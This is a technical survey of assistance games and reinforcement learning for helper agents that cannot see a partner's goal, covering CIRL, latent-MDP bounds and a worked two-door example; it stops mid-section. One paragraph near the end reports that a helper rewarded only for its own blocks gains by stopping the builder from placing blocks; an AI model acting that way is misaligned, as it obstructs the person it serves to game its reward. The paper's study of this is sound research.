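# Training a cooperative reinforcement learning agent when the other agent's values are hidden

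## The helping problem and what can be hidden from the learner

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up the helping problem in the video game Minecraft. One agent builds a house from a plan. A second agent helps, and can walk around the site, place blocks and remove them. It cannot see the plan, only the unfinished house and what the builder does next. Some help requires little knowledge of the plan. For example, once the builder has marked out a foundation, the helper can fairly safely dig it out. But if the helper guesses at the final decorations, it will mostly create extra work for the builder.

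The same gap in knowledge appears wherever one agent works for another. A desktop assistant can save its user clicks only if it can guess which folder the user wants, and a chatbot given an ambiguous request has to work out what the user meant. The *helper* is the agent trained to assist. The *helped agent*, human or artificial, is the one whose wishes define success. Its *values*, written θ, are the goal, preference or set of weights that determines those wishes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents' incentives among the capabilities that cooperation needs. Helping is in one respect an easy case of cooperation, because both agents want the same outcome and differ only in what they know.

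Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and is now usually a neural network. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and training aims for a high expected return. Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the reward still to come, and use its estimates to judge the action just taken. The critic is not needed after training. If the agent can observe everything in the current situation that affects what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

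### The assistance game

The usual formal model is the *assistance game*. It has a set S of world states, a set of actions for the helped agent and another for the helper, and a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for the probability of each next state. (The superscripts come from "human" and "robot".) It also has a set Θ of possible values, a discount factor γ, a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and values, and one reward function that both players share:

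R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

At the start of an episode, chance picks s₀ and θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the helped agent observes θ. At each step the players act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. A pair of policies then has the expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where the expectation runs over θ as well as over chance events in the world. The best helper by this measure is the one that does best on average across all the values its partner might have had, and it may do badly for a partner with unusual ones.

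θ can take quite different forms. In the house example, it is the finished building, specified block by block, and a correct block earns +1 while an incorrect one earns −1. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the program should pass. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) represents θ as a sentence in ordinary language describing what the user intends.

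The model has two origins. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that lacks only one piece of information, the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli named this model the hidden-goal MDP in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed it in a 2014 journal article under the 2007 title. In their version the user's policy is a fact about the environment and need not be good.

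In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it. They pointed out that a robot that learns people want coffee by watching them in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. It should keep the human's reward as its objective and use what it learns to pursue that reward better. They also made the human a player, who can choose an action partly to inform the robot.

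In their toy example, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first step and gains about 4 on the second. An agent that knows it has a helper therefore has reason to teach it, even though the reward function has no term for teaching.

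Later work credits both lines of research, for example *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). The players move at the same time in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, but alternate in Fern and colleagues' version. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's true task constant but lets the user's expression of it become more precise as the conversation goes on.

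### From two players to one

A two-player game is difficult for a learning algorithm because each player's best action depends on how the other plays. The designer can remove this difficulty by fixing the helped agent's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), for instance by training a model of human behaviour and leaving it unchanged. The game then reduces to a problem for the helper alone, and the reduction takes three steps.

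1. Fold the helped agent into the environment. From the helper's side, the chance of moving from s to s′ after action aᴿ is P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), with the sum running over the helped agent's actions. Averaging R in the same way gives the expected reward. The builder is now a moving part of the building site.
2. Treat the pair (s, θ) as the state. The s part changes from step to step and the θ part stays put for the whole episode. A helper that could observe both parts would face an ordinary MDP. The same learner with θ as an input is therefore the natural reference for what hiding θ costs, the *goal-visible baseline*.
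3. Take θ out of the helper's observations, leaving the world state and the helped agent's actions.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with proving that finding the helper's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP.

θ started out as a parameter of the reward alone. After the first step it also sits in the transition probabilities, because builders with different plans do different things. That is the only reason a helper which observes no rewards can learn anything about θ.

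Fern and colleagues also describe the same object as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. At the start of an episode, the helper is placed in one of them without being told which. Reinforcement learning researchers call this setup a *latent MDP*.

Either description implies that the helper's policy must depend on the history of the episode, not just the present state. Suppose the helper puts a block on top of a wall and the builder knocks it off. The wall looks the same as before, but the helper has learned how high it should be. A policy based only on the current wall would put the block back.

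The reduction gives the best helper for one particular πᴴ, so how well that helper works with real people depends on how closely πᴴ resembles them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't fix the helped agent's policy. Their proof uses a coordinator who sees only what both players see and, at each step, gives the helped agent a rule for choosing an action based on its values θ. The coordinator's problem is again a single-agent POMDP, with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and its solution is the best possible pair of policies. Two players could achieve this result if they agreed on their policies in advance, which a person and a machine can rarely do.

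### What the helper can infer

The helper's knowledge of θ at any moment is its *belief* b, a probability distribution over Θ. It starts at the prior, and each action of the helped agent changes it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ̃)

where the sum runs over all candidate values θ̃. Over a whole episode the belief is therefore proportional to the prior times the product of the probabilities that θ gives to each action so far.

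Suppose the helper thinks two plans are equally likely, one with a garage on the east side and one without. A builder who wants the garage puts the next block on the east side with probability 0.6, and a builder who doesn't want it does so with probability 0.2. Seeing one block placed on the east side raises the helper's probability of a garage from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and a second one, with the same placement probabilities, raises it to 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the helper's belief about the plan, so in principle the helper can forget the rest of the history.

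The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a model of the helped agent that covers more than the action in question. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, stress that the meaning of an action depends on the helped agent's entire policy, including what it would have done with other values. A block placed on the east side is weak evidence if the builder ignores the helper, but it could settle the question if the builder deliberately starts with the most telling part of the plan. A designer may also be unsure how the helped agent makes decisions. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the helper handles this by treating the agent's biases as hidden parameters and maintaining beliefs about both the biases and the reward function.

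The helper should not treat its own past actions as evidence about θ, because it chose them without knowing θ. Otherwise, a helper that has so far stood still might assume that it is part of a sensible team, infer from its own inaction that the goal requires no help, and keep standing still. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns against this inference.

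### Three things a designer can withhold

"The helper cannot see the goal" can mean different things in different papers. A designer can withhold θ from the policy's input, so that the finished helper has to act on history alone. The designer can also withhold rewards that depend on θ, so that the training algorithm gets no signal of how well an episode went by the helped agent's standards. Finally, the designer can withhold θ as a training aid, either as a label for a network that learns to predict θ or as an extra input to the critic. Information that is available during training but not to the finished policy is called *privileged information*.

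It may seem odd that a helper could train on the reward for a goal that it never gets to see. In simulation this is routine. The designer's program picks a plan, hands it to a simulated builder and scores the blocks that the builder and the helper place. The score goes to the training algorithm, and the helper's network receives only the history h of states and actions. In the simplest family of algorithms, policy gradients, the update to the network follows

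∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log πᴿ(aₜᴿ | hₜ) · Gₜ ]

where Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards. θ affects the size of Gₜ but is not an input to πᴿ. Over thousands of episodes the same kind of history turns up with different plans behind it, and the update favours whichever action paid best on average across them. The network is thus under pressure to act as if it held the right belief, though nobody has shown it a single plan. After training it needs no rewards at all.

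Woodward, Finn and Hausman (*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, 2019) train a helper in this way alongside an artificial partner, and only the partner's observations include the task. They withhold rewards and network updates until each task ends, so the helper has to learn from its partner's behaviour during the task.

The timing matters because a reward that the helper can observe during the episode is evidence about θ. A helper that places a block and sees +1 learns that the block belongs there, and Bayes' rule would need another factor to account for that reward. The helper in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game observes the reward after every round, but without θ it cannot work out what its other actions would have earned. The robot in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) has less information, since it sees which options the human picks but not the rewards they bring.

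Researchers have proposed four broad answers to the helping problem, and they differ in what they withhold:

| Approach | θ as input to the finished policy | Rewards that depend on θ, in training | θ as label or critic input, in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on memory and ordinary reinforcement learning | withheld | used | withheld |
| Infer the goal explicitly | withheld; an estimate may replace it | usually used | often used, as a label |
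| Show the values during training only | withheld | used | used |
| Help without knowing the values | withheld | withheld; a substitute replaces them | withheld |

Individual systems do not always fit one row. Woodward and colleagues use two designs. In the simpler one, each agent learns from its own observations and the joint reward, which is the pure memory approach. The other adds a shared value network that takes in both agents' observations during training. The partner's observations include the task, so the training procedure has access to θ.

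Methods for explicit inference also differ. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to predict the plan from the history, using the true plan as the label. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose and score guesses about the user's intent, without any training for the task.

Most work on privileged critics concerns hidden state in general. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) gives the critic the history and the true state, while the policy gets only the history. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) also gives the critic the history but allows any signal that depends on the state to replace the full state, which would cover a critic that receives the history and θ.

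*AvE* (2020) trains an agent to help a human without using the human's values. It rewards the agent for the human's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence the human has over what happens next. The only other term in the reward covers matters unrelated to the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adopts the same objective.

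### Hidden values and hidden surroundings

Most of this literature assumes that the helper can see the whole physical world. *NOPA* (2023), which studies household assistants, calls its setting a mixed-observability problem. Both agents see the state of the home, and the helper sees the main agent's actions but not its goal. Fern and colleagues make the same assumption for simplicity and regard extensions to a partly hidden world as fairly straightforward.

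Formally, a hidden goal and a hidden object are both unobserved parts of the state, so methods developed for one problem can be applied to the other. One example is the critic that Hansen, Ögren and Ernst (2026) developed for vision-based pursuit in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*. In practice, the two problems call for different behaviour. A helper that does not know what is behind a wall can go and look, but it cannot discover a builder's plan by searching the building site, because the evidence about the plan comes through the builder's behaviour or through rewards. The builder knows the plan and gains if the helper learns it, so the helper may be able to ask, or to try something and wait for a correction.

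Some settings hide both the other agent's values and part of the environment. In several of Woodward and colleagues' tasks, the helper does not know which kind of object to collect and sees only the cells near it. If it does badly, we cannot tell from the score alone whether it misjudged the goal or never came across the objects. A goal-visible baseline, which is given θ, can separate these causes if it has the same narrow field of view, because any remaining shortfall cannot come from the hidden values.

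## What hidden values cost a helper in theory

Hiding θ makes a helper perform worse even if its training goes perfectly, because it has to spend time watching before it acts and will sometimes misjudge the goal anyway. Training adds a further loss, because the learner has to work out what the other agent's behaviour means from episodes in which nobody tells it the goal. More training reduces the second loss but not the first. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment because both appear as a shortfall from the goal-visible baseline.

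### The two-door game

A small example shows how large the unavoidable loss can be. An agent is heading for a red door or a blue door, with equal probability, and a helper must open one of them. The helper receives a reward of +1 for opening the correct door and −1 for the wrong one, and cannot change its choice. Before choosing, it may watch as many of the agent's moves as it likes, but each move it watches reduces its reward by 0.1 to account for lost time. Each move points towards the correct door with probability 0.8 and otherwise towards the wrong one, independently of earlier moves.

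A helper that sees the goal opens the correct door at once and earns 1. Guessing blindly earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. Looking once and then opening the door the move points to earns 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average.

To see whether more looks are worthwhile, apply Bayes' rule. Each move multiplies the odds in favour of the door it points to by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so moves in opposite directions cancel out. The helper's belief therefore depends only on the lead d, the number of moves towards the favoured door minus the number towards the other. The odds are 4ᵈ to 1, and opening the favoured door is worth

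(4ᵈ − 1) / (4ᵈ + 1)

which comes to 0, 0.6, 0.882 and 0.969 for leads of zero to three, leaving aside what the helper has already spent on looking.

The best rule is to wait until one door leads by two moves. Its value is easiest to calculate by grouping the looks in pairs. When the doors are level, the next two moves both point to the correct door with probability 0.64 and both to the wrong one with probability 0.04. Otherwise they cancel, and the doors are level again. The helper therefore chooses the correct door with probability 0.64 / 0.68 = 16/17 ≈ 0.941. It needs 1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47 pairs on average, or 2.94 looks, for an average total penalty of 0.294. The rule is worth 16/17 − 1/17 − 0.294 ≈ 0.588.

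No other rule beats this. At a lead of three, even certainty would add only 0.031 to the value of opening the door, less than the 0.1 that another look subtracts, so the helper should stop. At a lead of two, another look raises the lead to three with probability 13/17 and otherwise cuts it to one. A lead of one can't be worth more than 1, so looking again is worth at most −0.1 + (13/17 × 0.969) + (4/17 × 1) ≈ 0.876. Opening the door is worth 0.882, so the helper should stop here too. At a lead of one, the helper should look again, because opening the door is worth 0.6 and looking again is worth −0.1 + (0.68 × 0.882) + (0.32 × 0.588) ≈ 0.688.

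| Helper | Chance of the correct door | Average looks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks once, then acts | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Waits for a lead of two | 0.941 | 2.94 | 0.588 |

Hiding the goal thus lowers a perfect helper's score by 0.412, with 0.294 lost to delay and 0.118 to opening the wrong door. A trained helper that scores 0.55 in this game is close to the best possible with a hidden goal, although it looks mediocre compared with the goal-visible baseline of 1.

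The size of the loss depends on the helped agent as much as on the helper. If 95% of the helped agent's moves pointed the right way, one look would be enough and the value would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The loss also depends on the penalty for waiting. With a penalty of 0.15 per look, the helper should act on the first move it sees, which is worth 0.45, because waiting for a lead of two would be worth only 0.441.

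### Learning without knowing the context

The perfect helper in this game knows that the doors are equally likely, how reliable the moves are and the penalty for a mistake. A learner has to find these things out, and the theory of latent MDPs bounds the number of episodes this takes. In these bounds, M is the number of MDPs in the set, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The randomly chosen MDP is the *context*, which for a helper means θ. The learner must find a policy within ε of the best possible without seeing the context, which in the two-door game means within ε of 0.588 rather than 1.

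Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, proved that in the worst case this takes a number of episodes of at least the order of

(SA/M)ᴹ / ε²

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. Its smallest version has two equally likely contexts, four buttons and two presses. In context 1, one particular button lets the learner through to the second press and the other three lead to a dead end. In context 2, that button leads to the dead end and the other three let the learner through. Whichever button the learner presses first, it therefore gets through half the time. The second press earns a reward of 1 only in context 1, and only for one particular button. Fifteen of the sixteen possible sequences produce exactly the same pattern of observations and no reward, so trying a wrong sequence only rules out that sequence.

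With M contexts and M presses, the learner has Aᴹ sequences to search. Replacing each stage of the lock with a small tree of states raises the number of effective choices per stage to about SA/M. If the final reward is a coin toss and the correct sequence only slightly improves the odds, the learner has to repeat each attempt many times to detect the difference, which adds the factor 1/ε².

The table shows what this means for S = 10 and A = 4, leaving out constant factors:

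| Contexts M | (SA/M)ᴹ | Episodes for ε = 0.1 | Growth from M = 2 | Growth if the context is revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3.3 million | 82 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 39 million | 977 | 4 |

This is still much better than the worst case for general POMDPs, where the number of episodes can grow as Aᴴ, or about 10¹⁸ with four actions and 30 steps. A hidden value that stays fixed for the whole episode is easier to handle than one that keeps changing, and the exponent for a fixed value is the number of contexts rather than the number of steps.

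In 2021 nobody knew whether an algorithm could learn with roughly as few episodes as the lower bound requires, except when every context is deterministic. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that does so without further assumptions about how the contexts differ. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, looks for a policy for which two of them make different predictions, and collects more data by splicing such policies together. Matching the joint probabilities of what happens at up to 2M − 1 moments in an episode is enough, so the learner does not have to match whole episodes and the exponent does not depend on H.

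"Tractable" here means that the number of episodes is polynomial for fixed M. The guarantee contains the factor (M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)²ᴹ⁻¹, along with logarithms and other terms. For two contexts, ten states, four actions and ten steps, that factor alone is about 7 × 10⁴⁹. The theorem establishes how the problem scales, but it can't be used to decide how long to train a helper.

### Finding out the context afterwards

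The last column of the table rests on a small change to the rules. Suppose the learner finds out the context at the end of each episode, when it is too late to use it in that episode. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2021 that the exponential dependence on M then disappears. They measure *regret*, the total amount by which the learner's episodes fall short of what a planner that knew the true model would have achieved. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret after K episodes is at most

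HS√(MAN), where N = HK is the number of actions taken.

Dividing by K shows that the average shortfall per episode falls in proportion to 1/√K. Reducing it to ε takes around H³S²MA/ε² episodes, a number that grows linearly with M.

Once the context is revealed after each episode, the algorithm groups episodes by context, counts how often each action led to each next state, and so estimates M separate MDPs. It adds an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried, then plans using a belief over contexts. The policy still has to act without knowing the context, so revealing the goal afterwards makes learning easier but does not change the 0.412 in the two-door game.

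A designer who trains a helper in simulation can nearly always reveal the goal in this way, because the goal is set in the simulator. This is the best theoretical argument for using θ as a label or as an input to the critic during training. But the theorem covers a specific algorithm that builds explicit models of small problems, and it does not automatically extend to neural networks trained by policy gradients.

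The same paper includes an experiment on randomly generated problems with M = 7 contexts, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps per episode. Most actions earn nothing. When the algorithm was told the true context after each episode, it converged to the optimal policy. When it had to infer the context and started from a random model, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy. When it started from a roughly correct model instead, it did as well as when it was told the contexts. Starting from a random model is hard because the learner needs a decent model of each context to sort episodes by context, and it has to learn those models from sorted episodes.

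Kwon and colleagues also tried to produce a good starting model from data alone. With three contexts, seven states and two actions, they used a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones, but the method failed when the contexts were too similar. These are toy problems, but they suggest a learner could struggle even on problems that aren't built as combination locks.

### When behaviour gives the goal away

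The lock is hard because the learner sees nothing that reveals the context until it has already found the answer. A helping problem would be hard in the same way if the helped agent's responses, averaged over its possible goals, looked the same whatever the helper tried. But most people and agents pursue their goals whether or not the helper does anything useful, and their moves differ from one goal to another, so watching them gives some evidence, as every look does in the two-door game.

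The formal version of this idea is *separation*. Two contexts are δ-separated if, in every state and for every action, their probabilities for the next state differ by at least δ in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. In the two-door game δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, if the state records the agent's latest move. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, proved that if a learner knows the model and picks the most likely context after n observed transitions, it is wrong with probability at most

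M · exp(−δ²n/2)

For two doors and an error of 5%, the formula gives 21 observations, though a helper using a majority vote would need only seven. The bound is loose, but it shows that the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. For a thousand equally well-separated goals, the formula gives 56.

If episodes are long enough for the learner to identify the context, it can learn from a polynomial number of them. The required length is on the order of log(M/ε)/δ², which Chen and colleagues showed is nearly the shortest possible. When episodes are somewhat longer than this threshold, the number their algorithm needs grows roughly as M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε². When episodes are shorter, no algorithm can solve every separated problem with a polynomial number of them. Kwon and colleagues' 2021 result for separated contexts required a good starting model and much longer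 episodes, with length growing with 1/δ⁴.

The condition that contexts differ in every state is strong. If the two doors stand at the end of a long corridor, an agent takes the same steps down it whichever door it wants. δ is therefore zero until the agent turns, even though the turn reveals which door it wants. Chen and colleagues also cover a version of this case. If any N steps are always enough to rule out all contexts but one, episodes of length 2N suffice for efficient learning, but much shorter episodes do not.

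Minecraft houses violate the strong condition in another way. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals in their building game at more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Many of those houses differ by a single block, so a builder would behave identically for almost the entire episode whichever one was the goal. But a helper doesn't need to tell such houses apart until it reaches the block that differs, and confusing them does little harm. Similarly, in one of the 2021 experiments, the estimated model took longer to converge as Kwon and colleagues made the contexts more alike, but the policy kept improving. They conjecture that a good policy needs accurate predictions more than accurate parameters.

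A helper may also get a hint before it starts, such as a vague request. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives a weak clue about the context at the start of every episode, with a dialogue system and an unknown user as its example. If different beliefs about the context lead to noticeably different predictions about the clue, an algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on M, but its regret over K episodes then grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. No algorithm can improve on that rate without bringing the exponential dependence back. After a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000 and √K is 1,000, ignoring constants.

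The extra regret comes from the policy acting on the clue. If only the training algorithm uses the clue, regret against the best policy that ignores it again grows as √K. A policy that responds to the clue is in effect a separate policy for each possible clue, and a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about a rare clue.

All these bounds count episodes and ignore computing time. Finding the best policy can be computationally hard even with the complete model. Chen and colleagues proved that estimating the best achievable value in polynomial time, even in well-separated problems, would imply P = NP. In the two-door game the calculation is short because the whole history reduces to one number, the lead.

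### Learning to work together

So far the helped agent has behaved in a fixed way. If it is learning too, the pair faces a different difficulty: they have to settle on what the helped agent's actions mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse this in their repeated game, where θ can change from round to round. Play lasts T rounds, the assistant responds to the human's action in each, and the shared reward lies between 0 and 1. Their measure of success is *assistance regret*:

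α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second sum is the reward the two agents actually received. With α = 1, the benchmark is the total reward of the best fixed pair, and a smaller α lowers it.

No efficient algorithm can achieve low regret in general for any α above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, unless RP = NP, which complexity theorists generally think is false. The difficulty comes from an old problem about covering a set. Suppose the human wants one of six items and can send only two signals, and the assistant can bring one of three trays, holding items 1 to 3, items 4 to 6, or items 2 to 5. The best code assigns the first two trays to the two signals and always delivers the right item. A greedy planner would start with the largest tray, and adding either of the others would leave one item uncovered. The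 best choice is easy to find in this example, but with many trays and signals, guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

The limit is on worst-case computing time. It doesn't mean that assistants will lose 37% of the available reward, and it doesn't apply to games small enough to solve by brute force.

For α = 1 − 1/e, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the two players efficient learning algorithms whose regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The human runs a procedure that plans for both players and rarely changes its plan. The assistant learns the best response to each human action from the rewards, allowing for occasional changes in the human's plan. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies, the human can announce a change of plan instead of leaving the assistant to discover it,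 and regret falls to the order of T^(1/2), the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round before constants.

The results assume the sequence of θs is fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each θ after seeing the earlier rounds, regret could grow in proportion to T. Two players who randomise independently cannot keep their code coordinated, and the adversary would pick the preference they were most likely to miscommunicate. With three possible preferences and two human actions, for example, the pair would lose at least T/6 compared with the best policies in hindsight.

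These are strong guarantees for a rather artificial situation. The human has to follow an optimisation algorithm that few people could carry out, and each θ lasts for a single exchange. Helping usually involves long interactions with a fixed preference, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list as a problem for future work.

A helper more often joins people who already have habits. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask how much data a newcomer needs to fit in. In their setting, two agents repeatedly play a game with N actions each, and each agent has a private type that determines its payoffs. The newcomer has records of play between members of the population it is joining, labeled with their types. It aims for low *altruistic regret*, which means that its partner should do about as well as in whichever of the game's efficient equilibria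 is worst for that partner. The two agents' payoffs can differ, so this setting is broader than an assistance game, but the newcomer's success is still measured by its partner's values.

The lower bound comes from a population whose members begin each game with a secret handshake, a series of k moves that they use to tell each other their types. With N actions, there are N²ᵏ possible joint openings. A newcomer that has never seen the one being used has to guess, and gets it right with probability 1/Nᵏ. With four actions and a three-move handshake, there are 4,096 openings, and the newcomer must have seen about 3,680 of them to keep its chance of failure below 10%. With five moves, there are more than a million openings. Knowing everyone's possible payoffs would not help the newcomer, because it would still not know the convention.

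The upper bound uses a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*. The newcomer copies members of the population for the first few moves, long enough for the pair to start playing well together. It then commits to a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the partner to keep playing well. The amount of data needed grows exponentially only with the length of the copying phase. With four actions and three moves of copying, the main factor is 4⁸, or 65,536. Copying throughout a game of 100 moves would raise that factor to 4²⁰².

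This works only if the population meets two conditions. First, its members must do reasonably well against any partner, so that they respond sensibly when the newcomer commits. Otherwise, a partner could punish the newcomer for the rest of the game after one mistake, so the newcomer would have to copy perfectly. Second, the members must cooperate well with each other, or even unlimited records may contain no good example to copy.

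### How a learner can settle on doing nothing

Bounds on the number of episodes describe what a well-designed algorithm can do, but ordinary policy-gradient training can fail more simply, by teaching the helper to leave everything alone.

To see how, give the helper in the two-door game a third option, leaving both doors shut, which pays 0. An untrained helper that looks once and then opens a door at random earns −0.1 on average. Suppose it gradually learns to follow the agent's move, opening the door it points to with probability q. Looking and then opening a door is now worth

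0.6(2q − 1) − 0.1

This is negative until q reaches about 0.58. Until then, the helper learns from its rewards that looking and opening doors is a waste of effort, because it can't yet interpret what it sees well enough. If it gives up before that point, it stops producing the episodes from which it could have learned what the moves mean.

An untrained helper's guesses do worse in the building game, where each position can hold one of nine kinds of solid block or stay empty. If the helper places a random block where the plan has one, it is right one time in nine and earns −0.78 on average. Placing a block where the plan has none always earns −1, while standing still earns 0.

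Noise makes it hard to learn anything more subtle. The reward is shared, so it depends on the builder's actions as well as the helper's. Suppose the builder's own score varies by about 20 points from one episode to the next, and a useful habit of the helper's is worth one point. It then takes 1,600 episodes to reduce the uncertainty in the average score to half a point. Hiding the goal adds more noise, because an action that is right on average will still be wrong for some goals. In the two-door game, a perfect helper opens the wrong door once in 17 episodes and gets −1 even though its decision was sound.

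Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, failed in Minecraft because the clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be wrong, so the policy settles on building little or nothing. They did not run a separate experiment to isolate this mechanism. On average, training still pushes the helper to act on the right belief, but that push can be too weak to detect among the noise, and it disappears once the helper stops acting.

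Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) had already described a similar problem in teams of learning agents, which they call the "lazy agent" problem, in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, two football players are rewarded for the team's goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots make the team's results worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. They also point out that agents receive spurious rewards for things their teammates did out of sight. A helper starts out like the weaker player, because its partner knows the goal and can usually do the job alone.

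One remedy is to give each agent a reward that depends more on its own actions. Sunehag and colleagues train a network to split the value of the team's situation into a sum of values, one for each agent, based on what that agent has observed and done. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the helper only for its own blocks, which reduced the noise, and the helper built slightly more. But they warn that this changes the problem and could be dangerous. A helper rewarded only for its own blocks gains by stopping the builder from placing blocks first.

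Inactivity is not always a training failure, either. If the agent in the two-door game stood still, so that looking revealed nothing, and a wrong door gave −3 instead of −1, a guess would earn −1 on average and the best helper would leave both doors shut. The goal-visible baseline would still earn 1, so a designer cannot tell from a large gap below it whether the helper has failed to learn or is right to do nothing. In a game this small, the designer can find out by giving the learner the correct belief as an input. If it then opens doors and earns more, the problem was in the learning.

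## The view that memory and ordinary reinforcement learning are enough

The simplest answer to the helping problem is to give the helper a memory and train it with reinforcement learning on many draws of θ, without adding a model of the helped agent or a second training objective. On this view, the helper will learn to infer θ anyway, because it gets less reward if it ignores the evidence about θ.

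### Why average reward is enough in principle

Suppose the helper has seen history h and is considering action a. Let Q(h, a; θ) be the return it would go on to earn with values θ if it then carried on with its best policy. The network receives only h, so what counts is how much action a earns on average over all the training episodes that contain h:

Σ b(θ | h) · Q(h, a; θ)

where the sum runs over θ and b(θ | h) is the share of those episodes in which the simulator had drawn θ. With enough episodes, this share is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The policy with the highest average return therefore picks the same actions as a perfect Bayesian, although nobody has written down a prior or a model of the helped agent. Researchers call such a policy *Bayes-optimal*.

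In the two-door game, the best rule is to wait until there have been two more moves towards one door than towards the other, and training on reward alone favours the same rule. In training episodes that begin with moves towards red, blue and red, or towards blue, red and red, looking again earns more on average than opening the red door. When the first two moves are both towards red, opening the red door earns more.

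The helper therefore only needs to keep a running count of red moves minus blue moves. It opens a door when the count reaches +2 or −2, so until then the count is always −1, 0 or 1. With this three-state memory, the helper can earn the full 0.588 without computing the probability that the agent wants the red door.

The repeated game studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gives this view some theoretical support. Their guarantee does not require the assistant to model θ, and it holds for any learning algorithm the assistant uses that adapts well enough to occasional changes. The support is limited because the human in that game does the coordinating.

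### Kinds of memory

The crudest kind of memory is a *frame history*, in which the network receives the last few observations together. In the two-door game, a helper that sees the last two moves can open a door after two moves in a row towards it, which is worth 0.571. This is slightly less than 0.588 because the helper opens the blue door after red, blue, blue, when blue leads by only one.

A *recurrent* network keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, and updates it at every step from the latest observation xₜ:

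sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

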